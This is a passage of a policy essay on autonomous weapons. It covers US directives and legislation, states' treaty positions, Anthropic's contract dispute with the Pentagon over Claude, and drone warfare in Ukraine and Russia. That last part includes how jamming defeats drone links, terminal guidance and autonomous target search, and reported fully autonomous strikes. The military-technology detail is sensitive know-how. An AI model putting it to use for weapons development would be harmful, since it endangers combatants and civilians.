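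On 5 June, in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), President Trump gave the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and told it to review the directive every year after that. He asked for "deliberate adoption" of AI systems that respect the chain of command, but he didn't specify what should change in the directive. He accused America's competitors of using autonomous technology "with little regard for appropriate human oversight", but his order never uses the phrase "human judgment".

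The order does require military AI to be "controllable", which it defines as the ability to monitor a system and correct it "as needed". A strict reading could rule out a munition that nobody can recall, while a lenient one could allow it because engineers can correct the software after the mission. So the order is compatible with either a stricter or a looser directive.

The 90 days ran out on 3 September, but the 2023 text still appeared to be the latest public version in early December 2026. The Pentagon may have missed the deadline, or it may have finished a revision without releasing it. In July, while the update was pending, Tan (2026) complained in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* that nobody could agree on what "autonomous weapons" means.

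A Pentagon official added to the confusion after the June order alarmed some senators, telling NOTUS that, under the directive, "a human operator has always been in the loop" (*The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*). But weapons that choose their own targets can pass the directive's review. The official may have meant only that some human is responsible for every attack. Either way, the assurance doesn't identify which weapons the Pentagon would refuse to build.

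Staffing is better evidence of an organisation's commitment than a promise is, because salaries cost money. In 2022 the Pentagon set itself 64 tasks for the responsible use of AI. By April 2026 it had completed 35 of them, or 55 per cent, against a target of 76 per cent by the end of the 2025 fiscal year. The office in charge had filled three of its ten posts. The Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, produced these figures, as reported in Bureaucracy Times' *Pentagon Pushes Battlefield AI While Oversight Plan Falls Behind Its Own Targets* (2026). Officials also acknowledged that weapons projects don't always follow the department's AI guidelines closely (Eisner, 2026, *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*).

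That looks like indifference, but constraints could also explain it, since the Pentagon was reorganising the office at the time and people who understand AI can earn more elsewhere. The auditors also found that the Pentagon counted finished tasks without measuring whether its AI had become more trustworthy, which is harder to excuse.

### What Congress has passed and what it hasn't

The defence bill that the Senate Armed Services Committee approved in June 2026 would turn much of the directive into law. A president can rewrite a directive alone, but changing a law takes a majority in both houses, so a legal limit is a more credible promise to a rival and a firmer constraint on the army.

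The committee also tried to specify what human judgment involves. Weapons would have to allow for supervision, include a way to stop an attack, have fail-safe manual controls, and record the data and logic behind each choice of target. These records would help investigators with cases like that of the Kargu-2 in Libya. The Pentagon would also have to log failures and near misses in a central repository.

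The bill would forbid AI from deciding whether to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. It would regulate autonomous weapons rather than ban them, which suggests that senators were more worried about badly controlled weapons than about autonomy itself. Republicans accepted language that came largely from two Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, so the rules aren't just one party's preference.

The Pentagon's testing office would have to make sure that these weapons work against a realistic enemy, but the Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funds by two-thirds. Legislators can easily write a testing requirement, so senators would show how much they want this one by funding the office.

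The bill had not reached the Senate floor when NOTUS wrote about it in June, and the rules do not appear to have become law by early December. Congress has enacted something milder. AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061* records a provision on notifying Congress when the Pentagon waives its own review. So far, then, lawmakers have insisted on hearing about exceptions without forbidding them. (The committee also wanted a new command for robotics, and the Pentagon is already setting one up, due to start work by October 2027 according to Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*.)

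### "If competitors choose to do so"

American officials have long warned that their restraint depends on other countries. A Congressional Research Service primer reports that some senior defence leaders think the United States "may be compelled to develop" lethal autonomous weapons if its competitors do. In 2016 Robert Work, then deputy defence secretary, said the United States might face a competitor more willing to hand authority to machines, and would then have to decide how best to compete.

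Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican from South Dakota, reasons the same way. He told NOTUS that rules for military AI have to take account of adversaries because "we're going to have to be able to respond" to their new weapons.

If this is sincere, it describes an assurance game, and verified restraint by China and Russia would be enough for the United States to hold back too. But a government in a prisoner's dilemma also has good reason to say the same thing, because the warning makes it look reluctant, may deter its rival, and gives it an excuse if it later builds the weapons.

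A government's offers in talks would help show whether it really prefers mutual restraint or only wants an excuse. If it prefers restraint, it should be eager to find out whether its rivals would accept limits, and willing to pay for inspections, while a government that only wanted an excuse would keep the talks vague. Weak offers don't prove bad faith, though, because a government might sincerely want limits on software but see no way to check them.

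### Definitions that forbid very little

China has called for a ban, which sounds like a stronger commitment. In April 2018 its diplomats in Geneva supported banning the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons, though not their development. In a position paper that year, and again in 2022, China listed five traits of the weapons it had in mind. Most readers take this to mean that a weapon needs all five. Here is how they would apply to a loitering munition that searches a wide area for tanks and carries a link through which its crew can call off the attack:

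| Trait in China's definition | Does the tank-hunting munition have it? |
|---|---|
| It is lethal | Yes |
| No human intervenes or has control at any stage of the task | No, since the crew can intervene |
| Nobody can stop it once it has started | No |
| It kills regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets | No, since it looks for tanks |
| It learns by itself and expands its abilities beyond what humans expect | No, since its software is fixed before launch |

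This munition is an autonomous weapon under the American definition but has only one of the five traits in China's. Removing the link would add one or two more, but the munition would still look for tanks and run on fixed software. Hardly any general would want a weapon with all five traits, because it would be as dangerous to its owner as to the enemy. China gives up almost nothing by renouncing such weapons, so its promise may be sincere but is poor evidence of what it prefers.

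Britain's 2017 military doctrine similarly reserved the word "autonomous" for systems that could understand a commander's higher-level intent, which no machine of the time could do. This allowed ministers to say truthfully that Britain had no such weapons and no plans for any. In 2018 a House of Lords committee complained that the definition was out of step with those of other governments. Since 2022 Britain has opposed weapons that operate without "context-appropriate human involvement", a phrase about as open to interpretation as the Pentagon's "appropriate levels".

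Russia has been more open about wanting no new limits. Its diplomats argue that the existing law of war is enough, and they oppose a new binding treaty. Israel, which makes the Harpy, also opposes one, and argues that autonomy could make attacks more precise and so spare civilians. Both governments lose some goodwill by taking these positions, which makes the positions more believable than a vague promise of human control. They show that Russia and Israel want to remain free to build autonomous weapons, but not which ones they will build.

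More than 120 states favour a binding treaty. Many of them support a two-part approach: a ban on weapons that people can't control or that target people, and rules for the rest. Austria has led the campaign at the United Nations, and Costa Rica and Mexico are prominent supporters. Few of these states could lead a race in autonomous weapons or expect to need them soon, so their support, like Austria's or Costa Rica's support for banning landmines, is weak evidence that they would give up a weapon they needed.

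In 2013 Pakistan became one of the first governments to call for a ban on autonomous weapons. Moral conviction might explain this, but a ban would also serve Pakistan's interests. India, its powerful neighbor and enemy, has a much larger economy and would probably win an arms race.

### Votes in New York and talks in Geneva

In November 2023 the disarmament committee of the UN General Assembly passed its first resolution on autonomous weapons by 164 votes to 5. The United States voted for it, Russia and India voted against, and China and Israel abstained. Two years later the committee voted 156 to 5 for a resolution that called more strongly for negotiations. The United States and Israel joined Russia in voting against it.

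Differences between the two texts account for some of the change, but the United States had also changed presidents. This illustrates Patell and Guest's type shift problem, because a rival reassured by the 2023 vote had lost that reassurance by 2025. General Assembly resolutions are not binding, so a state gives up little by voting yes. Voting no against such a large majority is mildly embarrassing, so it is slightly better evidence of a state's intentions.

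Governments have held the more detailed talks in Geneva, where decisions need consensus, so a single state can block them. On 21 November 2026, after 13 years of discussion, they agreed to start developing international rules. Experts have two years to draft a text, and governments left open whether it will be binding. *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (*The Science Diplomat*, 2026) reports that the United States had proposed a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement and that Russia also resisted binding rules.

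Governments agreed to write a text without committing to accept it, so we learn little from that decision about what the military powers would give up. We should learn more from the drafting, because governments will have to choose between definitions. If China insists on all five of its traits, or the United States on "appropriate" judgment without saying what that means, we will know that they want to stay free to build these weapons. A state that accepted a narrow but clear rule, such as a ban on weapons that search for people in towns, would be giving up something its army might want.

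### Two accounts of one summit

The leaders of the United States and China met in Shenzhen that same month and discussed AI. Trump said he and Xi Jinping had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails", but gave no details. In China's account, the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". *The AI arms race has a new front* (Catherine Thorbecke, 2026) compares the two versions. The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, went further and said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America found no such agreement in any written statement released after the talks.

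The promise may have been real anyway, since leaders do reach understandings they don't publish. But an unwritten promise is easy to deny later, and this one is so loose that it would be hard to break even if both sides had signed it. A commander who sends a munition to hunt tanks in a valley is "involved" in the decision, and under China's definition, a weapon with an off switch arguably stays under human control.

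Joe Biden and Xi Jinping had made a much clearer promise in November 2024, when they affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments put it in writing. It applied to one rare decision that presidents want to make themselves, and it required neither army to give up a weapon it was developing.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Companies also make declarations about autonomous weapons, and in 2026 one of them faced consequences for it. Anthropic had relaxed its terms for national security customers, but its contracts still prohibited using its AI model, Claude, for "lethal autonomous warfare" or "mass surveillance of Americans". Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that Hegseth met the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February and gave him three days to accept "all lawful uses", and that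 Anthropic refused on 26 February.

The next day, Trump ordered federal agencies to "immediately cease" using Anthropic's technology, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). Hegseth moved to designate the company a supply chain risk, a label meant to protect the government from threats such as sabotage and spying. The Pentagon then cancelled its contracts with Anthropic and gave its staff up to 180 days to remove Claude.

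Amodei's public statement on the day of the refusal supports Horowitz's account that Anthropic objected to autonomous weapons because its models weren't ready. Amodei wrote that such weapons might prove critical to national defence, and he offered to work with the Pentagon to make the models more reliable. He objected to mass surveillance on principle because he thought it incompatible with democratic values. The company's restraint on weapons, by contrast, depended on whether the weapons would work, so better models could end it.

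After its refusal, Anthropic told the court that it might lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. A company that didn't care about its limits would probably have dropped them rather than risk that loss, though Anthropic might have expected to gain customers or recruits by standing firm. Because it defended both limits together, we can't tell from the potential loss how much it objected to each of the two uses.

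In the dispute, Pentagon officials objected to a supplier having any say at all. Fox News' *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict* quotes a post by Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, saying that military authority belongs to the president and the department, "not a tech company". This objection is limited evidence of the Pentagon's plans, because a government can want the right to use a model in any lawful way without planning to put it in a weapon. But the Pentagon was willing to lose a leading model to keep that right, so it must have valued the right quite highly.

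Anthropic sued in two courts because the government had used two different laws. In August a federal judge in California set aside one designation. She called the government's record "slim" in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). She found that the Pentagon had illegally punished the company for criticising its views on AI (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

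On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, which was still pending in November. Meanwhile, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems. The government was also likely to appeal the California ruling, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026).

### How a supplier's preference becomes an army's constraint

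Anthropic said that it had no remote "kill switch" for Claude. The appeals court replied that the company shapes the model's behaviour each time it trains a new version, and that the Pentagon can't keep using old versions forever. Unlike a maker of shells, which has no influence over them once they are in the army's warehouse, a maker of AI models can build its own moral limits into the next update, and the army would find it hard to detect them.

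The majority accepted that Anthropic's intentions were noble, but those intentions made no difference to the ruling because the legal definition of the risk, it wrote, "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". A military planner likewise has to do without the model, whatever the company's reasons.

At the hearing in May, Judge Gregory Katsas worried that the model was "still unpredictable" and Judge Neomi Rao called it "a fundamental black box", as Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports. They treated this as a reason for the Pentagon to distrust the supplier, though Amodei had given much the same reason for keeping such models out of autonomous weapons.

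How tightly a supplier can constrain an army depends on the army's alternatives. Suppose a weapon is worth 6 to the army and would cost 4 to build with the best model. If the supplier of that model refuses and using the second-best model raises the cost to 5.5, the army still gains 0.5, so it builds the weapon. If the second-best model raised the cost to 7, the army would hold back even without moral objections or a law against the weapon. If every capable supplier refused, the army could not build the weapon until the government trained its own model.

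In 2026 the Pentagon had other suppliers besides Anthropic. Elon Musk's xAI had accepted the "all lawful use" terms before the deadline, and OpenAI announced an agreement to supply models for classified networks within hours of the order against Anthropic. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the agreement banned domestic mass surveillance and required human responsibility for the use of force, including with autonomous weapons. By his account, the Pentagon accepted terms from OpenAI close to those it had punished Anthropic for demanding. The condition on weapons is looser than Anthropic's, though, because a commander can be responsible for an attack without having chosen the target.

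Some OpenAI and Google staff disagreed with their employers and filed, in their personal capacities, a brief supporting Anthropic. Several technology industry associations filed another. If enough engineers refused to work on such weapons, they could constrain even a company willing to sell them.

The June presidential order should weaken this kind of constraint. It directs agencies to bring in models from several vendors, so that no one company's refusal matters much. It also makes refusing riskier for suppliers by directing agencies to end contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that repeatedly act against the order's policies. Exceptions can last no more than a year.

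Karen Henderson, the dissenting appeals judge, thought the ruling would have the same effect. She argued that Congress had aimed the law at deception and sabotage, and that Anthropic had been open about its limits. She warned that, under the majority's reading, whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept the defence secretary's demands or risk the same label. If she is right, other suppliers will have good reason to keep quiet about their doubts, and their public support for "all lawful uses" will be weak evidence of what they think of autonomous weapons.

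## What the war in Ukraine shows about need, jamming and human control

Most governments that promise human control over weapons are at peace, but Ukraine has had to decide how much to leave to software while fighting Russia's larger army, which invaded in February 2022. Both armies badly need drones that keep working when the enemy jams their radio links, and both have dropped many of the limits that slow weapons programmes in peacetime. If states held back only because they lacked a need, drones that search for their own targets should be common over Ukraine by now.

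After nearly five years of war in Ukraine, software still seems to choose the target only rarely. McAuliffe (2026), in *Ukraine war speeding lethal race toward fully autonomous drones*, reports that both sides have used semi-autonomous drones in combat and are racing towards full autonomy. She finds it plausible that hundreds or thousands of fully autonomous drones will be operating within a few years.

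### How jamming breaks a drone's link

The typical Ukrainian strike drone is a small quadcopter with an explosive charge. A pilot some kilometres away flies it by watching the feed from a camera in its nose, so the radio link has to carry video one way and commands the other. A jammer transmits noise on the same frequencies, and the link fails when the noise drowns out the signal at either end.

Radio signals weaken with the square of the distance. If the pilot and the jammer transmit at the same power over open ground, then at the drone

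jammer's strength ÷ pilot's strength = (distance to pilot ÷ distance to jammer)²

When the pilot is 10 km from the drone and the jammer is 2 km from it, the jammer's noise is 25 times as strong as the pilot's commands. When the drone is 200 metres from the jammer, the noise is about 2,500 times as strong. So a jammer next to a tank interferes most in the last seconds of the flight, when the pilot most needs to steer.

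The Russians use two kinds of jammer, according to CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, an interview study from March 2025. Portable ones protect valuable equipment within 200 to 300 metres. Larger ones, with their own generators, disrupt drones over much wider areas. Ukrainian jammers also bring down Ukrainian drones, because both sides use the same airspace and often the same frequencies.

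Pilots also lose control of drones when there is no jamming. A drone that dives behind a hill or a building can drop out of radio contact just before it hits. The signal can also arrive two or three seconds late, and a truck travelling at 60 km/h moves 33 to 50 metres in that time.

### Cable, terminal guidance or autonomous search

One way to avoid jamming is to replace the radio link with a cable. A fibre-optic drone unspools a thin glass cable behind it, which carries the video and commands as light. Radio noise has no effect on it, and the pilot stays in control until impact. But each drone still needs a pilot, the spool uses weight that could have gone to explosives or batteries, the cable can snag or break, and the drone can fly no farther than the cable's length.

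A drone with terminal guidance still uses a radio link, but for less of the flight. Manufacturers told CSIS that the VGI-9 was one of the most widely used systems of this kind. The pilot enters a PIN before the mission so that an enemy who captures the drone can't use its targeting software. In flight, the screen shows how strong the signal is compared with the noise. If the drone meets jamming, the pilot can switch on a cruise control that holds its height, speed and direction until it has passed through. The pilot then looks for a target, confirms it by eye and locks on. The software flies the drone into the target, although the pilot can still make small corrections if the link survives.

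The pilot has to lock on to the target before the drone enters the jammed area. Early recognition software worked from about 300 metres, barely beyond a portable jammer's range. By early 2025 it worked from an average of 1 km in combat, about 700 metres beyond the jammer's range.

A drone with autonomous search needs no link after launch, because it flies to an area and finds a target there by itself. The Ukrainian company ZIR System told CSIS it was working towards this. Its software can already recognise infantry, tanks and artillery, as well as civilian cars and minivans. A pilot who sees a minivan near the front can watch it for a while or ask someone about it before deciding whether to attack, while a drone on its own has to make that decision from the picture.

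| | Fibre-optic cable | Terminal guidance | Autonomous search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the target | The pilot, who can change it until impact | The pilot, before the link fails | Software |
| Jamming it defeats | Any jamming of the pilot's link | Jamming close to the target | Jamming anywhere on the route |
| Main weakness | The cable's length and fragility | The pilot must see the target first | The software must recognise the target alone |

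Jamming creates a need for autonomous search only in some places. If the jammer covers 300 metres and the pilot can lock on from 1 km, terminal guidance is enough. If the jammer covers 5 km and the target is in the middle, the pilot never sees it clearly. The army then has to control the drone through a cable, wait for the target to move, or let the drone search. Armies need autonomous search more as jammers get stronger, and less as cameras improve and cables get longer.

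Drones that fly deep into Russia have to cross a belt of jamming about 60 km wide along the border, often without satellite navigation. Some follow a route of more than 1,000 points and check their position by comparing camera images with stored pictures of the ground. This takes a lot of autonomy, but the drones don't choose their targets, because planners picked the refinery or airfield weeks before. A human operator also does most of the steering at the end of the flight for the Lyutyi, a drone that CSIS credits with up to 80 per cent of successful attacks on Russian refineries.

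### What guided drones achieved

Researchers at CSIS interviewed dozens of Ukrainian officials and Ukrainian and American manufacturers. They found that autonomous navigation raised the share of drone strikes that reached their target from around 10–20 per cent to around 70–80 per cent. Hitting a target now took one or two drones instead of eight or nine.

The two findings are consistent. If each drone has a chance p of hitting, an army needs on average 1/p drones for each hit, which is about eight at 12 per cent and 1.3 at 75 per cent. Suppose an ordinary drone costs $500 and the guidance module adds $100, the top of the range that one Ukrainian maker quoted. Each hit then costs about $4,200 with ordinary drones at 12 per cent and $800 with guided drones at 75 per cent, even though each guided drone is more expensive.

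The modules probably do raise success rates, but these figures are rough. They come from interviews, some with people who sell the modules, not from a trial that compared similar drones against similar targets. Operators also said that highly skilled pilots succeeded 30 to 50 per cent of the time without a module, so using one improves their results much less than a beginner's. A "success" meant getting within a reasonable radius of the target, which might leave a tank damaged but not destroyed.

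In 2024 the Ukrainian army began buying 10,000 drones with AI features, equal to about 0.5 per cent of the nearly 2 million drones the country built that year. The army had strong reasons to buy more, since these drones could quadruple its hits, so the order was probably small because the AI modules were still new.

None of these drones was fully autonomous. CSIS concluded that full autonomy was absent from the battlefield mainly because the technology, and AI in particular, wasn't ready. Sensors failed in bad weather. Software lost fast or camouflaged targets, and both armies put out decoys such as inflatable tanks. CSIS heard about these constraints from manufacturers, who had little reason to invent them because they usually exaggerate what their products can do.

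The same interviewees also said that humans should keep the decision to attack. In the long term, the army aims to use autonomy wherever it helps and leave people only that decision. But keeping a human in charge puts an army at little disadvantage until the software works well enough for the human to slow it down.

Ukraine's larger goal is to get its soldiers out of direct combat, because it has fewer of them than Russia. That doesn't require software that chooses targets. In December 2024, Ukrainian forces attacked near the village of Lyptsi with dozens of ground robots and drones and no infantry. People operated every machine by remote control.

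### Fewer rules and more pilots

Several of the constraints that CSIS described have since loosened, most obviously the bureaucratic ones. In July 2025 Ukraine's defence ministry exempted single-use drones and small reusable ones from the flight rules for state aircraft. Shevko (2025) reports in *Ukraine scraps outdated drone rules to meet battlefield needs* that most drones no longer need an entry in the aircraft registry and that the ministry eased the medical requirements tied to small drones. Ukraine also reportedly cut the time to approve some new systems to as little as two weeks.

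Quick approval makes it less likely that paperwork kept autonomous drones away from the front. It also means less testing. In two weeks, a developer can learn whether a drone flies and hits targets, but can hardly learn whether it confuses soldiers with civilians in snow, smoke and fading light. Ukraine learns much of this in combat, where the mistakes may go unrecorded.

Ukraine also reportedly trained more than 50,000 drone pilots in 2025. This reduces the need for autonomy, just as South Korea's many border guards left little need for an automatic gun. Two million drones divided among those pilots would be 40 each for the year, or less than one a week. Even with twice as many drones, a shortage of pilots would hardly have forced Ukraine to let drones select their own targets. Terminal guidance also makes pilots easier to replace. According to CSIS, soldiers could learn to operate drones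 with autonomous features in 30 minutes to a day.

However, drone pilots can be killed, and Russia has formed a unit called Rubicon to find and attack Ukrainian ones, according to RBC-Ukraine's *AI will remove drone operators from battlefield*. Mykhailo Fedorov, then Ukraine's digital minister, responded that pilots should be able to fly a drone at the front from any city in the country, with autonomy as the next stage. Flying from a city again keeps the human pilot and moves him somewhere safer, but it depends on a link from the city to the front, so it works worst where jamming is heaviest.

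The technology has moved more slowly than the paperwork. The Kyiv Independent's *AI drones in Ukraine* reports that hardware limits put full autonomy "well out of reach". Deputy defence minister Yuriy Myronenko was more hopeful about interceptors, drones that shoot down other drones. In the BBC's *The new AI arms race changing the war in Ukraine*, he said Ukraine had partly built autonomous targeting into some devices but had not finished a complete system. Interceptors pose smaller technical and moral problems than drones that hunt soldiers, because their targets stand out against the sky and have nobody on board.

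### The test near Bakhmut

Ukraine may have let drones choose human targets long before this. In June 2026 the drone maker Alexander Kokhanovskyy told *New Scientist* about a test two years earlier, the attack near Bakhmut that Castellanos-Jankiewicz mentions. According to Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026), which retells the interview, the army sent ten quadcopters to the front in what Kokhanovskyy called "Terminator mode". He said they searched for targets and attacked with no connection to an operator, not even a video feed.

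Nobody could watch the attack, so the Ukrainians flew piloted drones over the area afterwards and concluded that it had hit "a couple of soldiers, one truck". That is a reasonable inference, but artillery and ordinary drones were killing people on that part of the front every day, so without video it is hard to be sure which weapon killed these soldiers.

Kyiv hasn't confirmed the test, and Gerald Mako thinks it probably won't (*Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine*, Small Wars Journal, 2026). Kokhanovskyy also has a commercial interest. *Line Crossed?* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) reports that he wants Ukraine to relax its rules and is building a battery of 64 autonomous interceptors that will need humans only at the last step. But his account would shock many people, and he gave it at an event hosted by a Ukrainian embassy, so it would have been a risky story to invent.

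If the account is true, the drones had a relatively easy task, because their software didn't have to tell soldiers from civilians. "Everything it sees will be killed," Kokhanovskyy said. The people who launched the drones made that distinction themselves by choosing a place where they expected to find only Russians. The American CAPTOR mine relied on the same method when it waited for submarines in deep water. The method works less well on land, where the drones would also have attacked a wounded man, a soldier trying to surrender or a lost Ukrainian patrol if they had seen one.

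The success rate doesn't look impressive either. It was 30 per cent if three drones made the three hits. If the two soldiers were sitting in the truck, one drone might have made all three, and the rate would be 10 per cent. Drones with terminal guidance reached 70 to 80 per cent. The comparison is unfair if the drones found nothing else to attack, but finding targets is part of the job that the software took over from the pilots.

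A drone that searches for its own target has to succeed at more steps than one whose pilot has already found the target. Suppose the search drone finds a target half the time, recognises it 80 per cent of the time and then hits it 75 per cent of the time. It succeeds overall 30 per cent of the time (0.5 × 0.8 × 0.75). The piloted drone only has to hit the target, so it would succeed 75 per cent of the time. An army with plenty of pilots would then get more from its drones by keeping the pilots.

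That may be why Ukraine didn't repeat the test, but the government has given no reason. One academic who spoke to *New Scientist* concluded that the attack must have shown that humans make drones more effective. The academic inferred this from the lack of a second test, but legal objections, worry about Western opinion or good enough terminal guidance could also explain it. There may also have been a second test that remains secret, since the first stayed secret for two years.

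### What Ukraine's rules forbid

Ukraine has a rule against such attacks, though descriptions of it vary. UNITED24 Media, a Ukrainian state-backed outlet, writes in *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?* that the defence ministry prohibits fully autonomous operation and requires humans to verify targets in the final stages. Tom's Hardware describes a narrower ban, on fully autonomous final-stage targeting of humans. Mako writes that Ukraine prohibits AI in the final stage of interception. That can't be literally true, because the army buys terminal guidance, which uses AI at that stage.

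The rule most plausibly means that software may steer a drone into its target once a person has approved the target. It is less clear whether the rule also covers attacks on empty vehicles or other drones. It is also unclear whether the rule existed in mid-2024, so the Bakhmut test may not have broken it.

The rule doesn't seem to be part of a worked-out policy. UNITED24 Media reports that Ukraine has no official policy or framework for AI-driven autonomous weapons, and CSIS found in 2025 that Ukrainian law didn't define them. Officials at the embassy event said the government was already discussing with defence companies how to loosen the rule.

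Ukrainian soldiers can also consult *The Use of Unmanned Systems in Armed Conflicts* (2026), a booklet of guidelines from the humanitarian organisation Geneva Call. It defines autonomous systems much as the Pentagon does, but calls for "meaningful human control" over both the choice of target and the moment of attack, so a weapon used this way would hardly count as autonomous under that definition.

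The booklet also recommends that an autonomous drone return to base, shut down or make itself harmless if it loses contact. This would protect bystanders from stray drones. But armies want these drones mainly because they keep attacking after they lose contact, so the advice would remove most of their military value. Commanders can follow the advice and still keep that value by treating terminal guidance as semi-autonomous. The guidelines are only recommendations, so a drone maker can ignore them without breaking a law.

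Ukraine's requirement for a human to approve the target looks more significant because the ministry suspended other requirements, such as registration, that it considered irrelevant in wartime. The ministry may have kept human approval out of a moral preference, or because registration hindered the army every day while human approval hindered it little as long as autonomous search worked badly.

Developers give both kinds of reason. The Cairo Review's *Governing AI Under Fire in Ukraine* attributes their insistence on human control to "military pragmatism and ethical caution". Geneva Call also warns in its booklet that violations of the law of war could harm Ukraine's international standing, a serious risk for a country that relies on foreign weapons and money. This harm counts as a normative cost in the rule for when a state builds, but it would shrink if Ukraine's allies stopped caring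 about violations.

Andrew Hoskins, a professor at the University of Edinburgh, told UNITED24 Media that the idea of a human in the loop was "a nonsensical argument", because operators come under pressure to defer to the machine's speed and authority. That is a fair concern when a tired pilot has a few seconds to approve a target marked on a screen. But the pilot still decides where the drone goes and can decline to lock on, whereas the ten quadcopters near Bakhmut had nobody who could decline.

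### Russian drones and the deaths in Zaporizhzhia

Russia has been less reluctant to let software choose targets. Ukrainian military intelligence says that the V2U, the drone that Bondar and Mande singled out, can search for and select targets on its own and navigates by comparing camera images with stored pictures of the ground. Ukrainian officers have also described Shaheds, long-range attack drones of Iranian design, that carried a thermal camera and an AI computer. An ordinary Shahed flies to coordinates entered before launch, so it can hit a power station but not a truck that has driven off. A camera and recognition software might let it chase the truck. The same parts could instead only help it navigate, so finding them in a wreck doesn't prove that the drone chose a target.

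The best-documented case is from the city of Zaporizhzhia, where a Russian Molniya, a cheap fixed-wing drone, exploded near a petrol station on 6 July 2026 and killed a 19-year-old student and two men aged 41 and 48. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), which summarises an investigation by *The New York Times*, reports that an operator had sent the drone to the petrol station and that the software was supposed to choose what to hit on the final approach. Its developers had trained it to recognise propane tanks, according to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026). The drone failed to get round a nearby building and never reached the tanks.

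Ukrainian investigators had several reasons to think that no human was steering. The drones that struck the city carried cameras but no antennas for contact with an operator. This one flew in a group of about six, and none of them sent radio signals. That is weak evidence by itself, because drones that fly to fixed coordinates or trail a cable don't send radio signals either. The contents of the drone's computer are stronger evidence. The computer was an Nvidia Jetson Orin, a civilian module that costs a few hundred dollars. The Russians hadn't encrypted it, and experts found terrain images for navigation and code that showed which kinds of object the drone was meant to recognise and attack.

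Nobody had evidence like that for the Kargu-2 in Libya, but it still has gaps. Almost all of it comes from Ukrainian officials and experts, who have an interest in showing Russia at its worst. The reporters photographed the modules in two other drones, and the wreckage of the one that killed three people doesn't appear in the article. Nvidia confirmed that the photographs showed its computer, but that isn't evidence of what software it ran. There also seems to be no record of the choice the drone made in its last seconds, so the code is evidence only of what it was built to do.

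Meduza called the drone "fully autonomous", as did Ruberry (2026) in *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians*. This is debatable under the Pentagon's definition, because the operator had picked one petrol station and the software only had to pick a tank within it. The drone was semi-autonomous if the tanks at that station count as a specific group of targets, like a particular formation of enemy vehicles, but it was an autonomous weapon if it was free to attack any propane tank it came across on the way.

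The software's choice of target may not have caused the deaths, either. A person decided to attack a petrol station in a city, and the drone hit the wrong place because it couldn't steer round a building. A skilled pilot might have avoided the building and blown up the propane instead, which could easily have killed more people. Kateryna Bondar accurately called the attack the first documented case of civilian deaths from a Russian drone with an autonomous system, but that doesn't establish how much the autonomy was to blame.

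Export controls did little to keep this type of computer out of Russia. Nvidia said it didn't sell the modules there but couldn't track them once resellers had them. Ukrainian intelligence found another in a new Russian cruise missile, with markings that dated it to March 2025, well after the West had restricted such exports. Germany's Quantum Systems puts the same type of computer in the reconnaissance drones it sends to Ukraine.

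### Applying the three tests

Need has been extreme since 2022, yet Meduza reports that for most of the war both armies used machine vision at scale only to follow targets that a person had already chosen. Moral scruples are an unlikely reason for Russia's restraint, since it opposes new limits on autonomous weapons and has bombed Ukrainian cities throughout the war. Because two governments with such different scruples both held back, the cause is probably something they share, such as inadequate software or a substitute that works well enough.

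The word "extreme" understates how much a state's need for a weapon depends on the substitute it already has. Ukraine desperately needs drones that hit their targets, but it needs autonomous search only to the extent that search improves on its current drones. Suppose the army values a fleet with terminal guidance at 9 and a fleet that also searches for itself at 10. The value in the rule is the extra 1, so drawbacks of 2 are enough to stop the project. If Russian jammers cut the value of guided drones to 4, the extra value of search rises to 6, and the army builds the searching fleet even though its scruples and its software haven't changed.

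Both armies have also moved towards autonomous weapons as their constraints eased. Ukraine says that Russia has been testing autonomous drones in Zaporizhzhia since May 2026. Fedorov, who had since become defence minister and lost the job in July, said that Ukraine was testing AI systems in Crimea that select their own targets. Nobody has reported deaths from those tests. *Ex-defense minister Fedorov announces new 'Army of Robots' initiative* (Farrell, 2026) reports that in September he launched a venture that aims to replace humans on the battlefield. He therefore now has a commercial interest in promoting such systems, but he was also admitting that Ukraine tests weapons of a kind it officially restricts.

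If Fedorov and Kokhanovskyy are both right, norms against autonomous weapons are not strong enough to stop Ukraine from experimenting with them, though they may still prevent routine use. The remaining restraint seems to come from immature software, good substitutes and a modest preference for human control, in roughly that order of importance. That order is a judgement based mainly on the comparison with Russia and on what drone makers told CSIS.

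The influence of a rival's behaviour is harder to judge, because neither side clearly copied the other. Ukraine's test near Bakhmut came about two years before the first Russian tests for which Ukraine has given a date, but it was secret, so Russia may not have known about it. The Crimean tests became public shortly after Russia began flying autonomous drones at Zaporizhzhia, but Ukraine had been working towards those tests for years.

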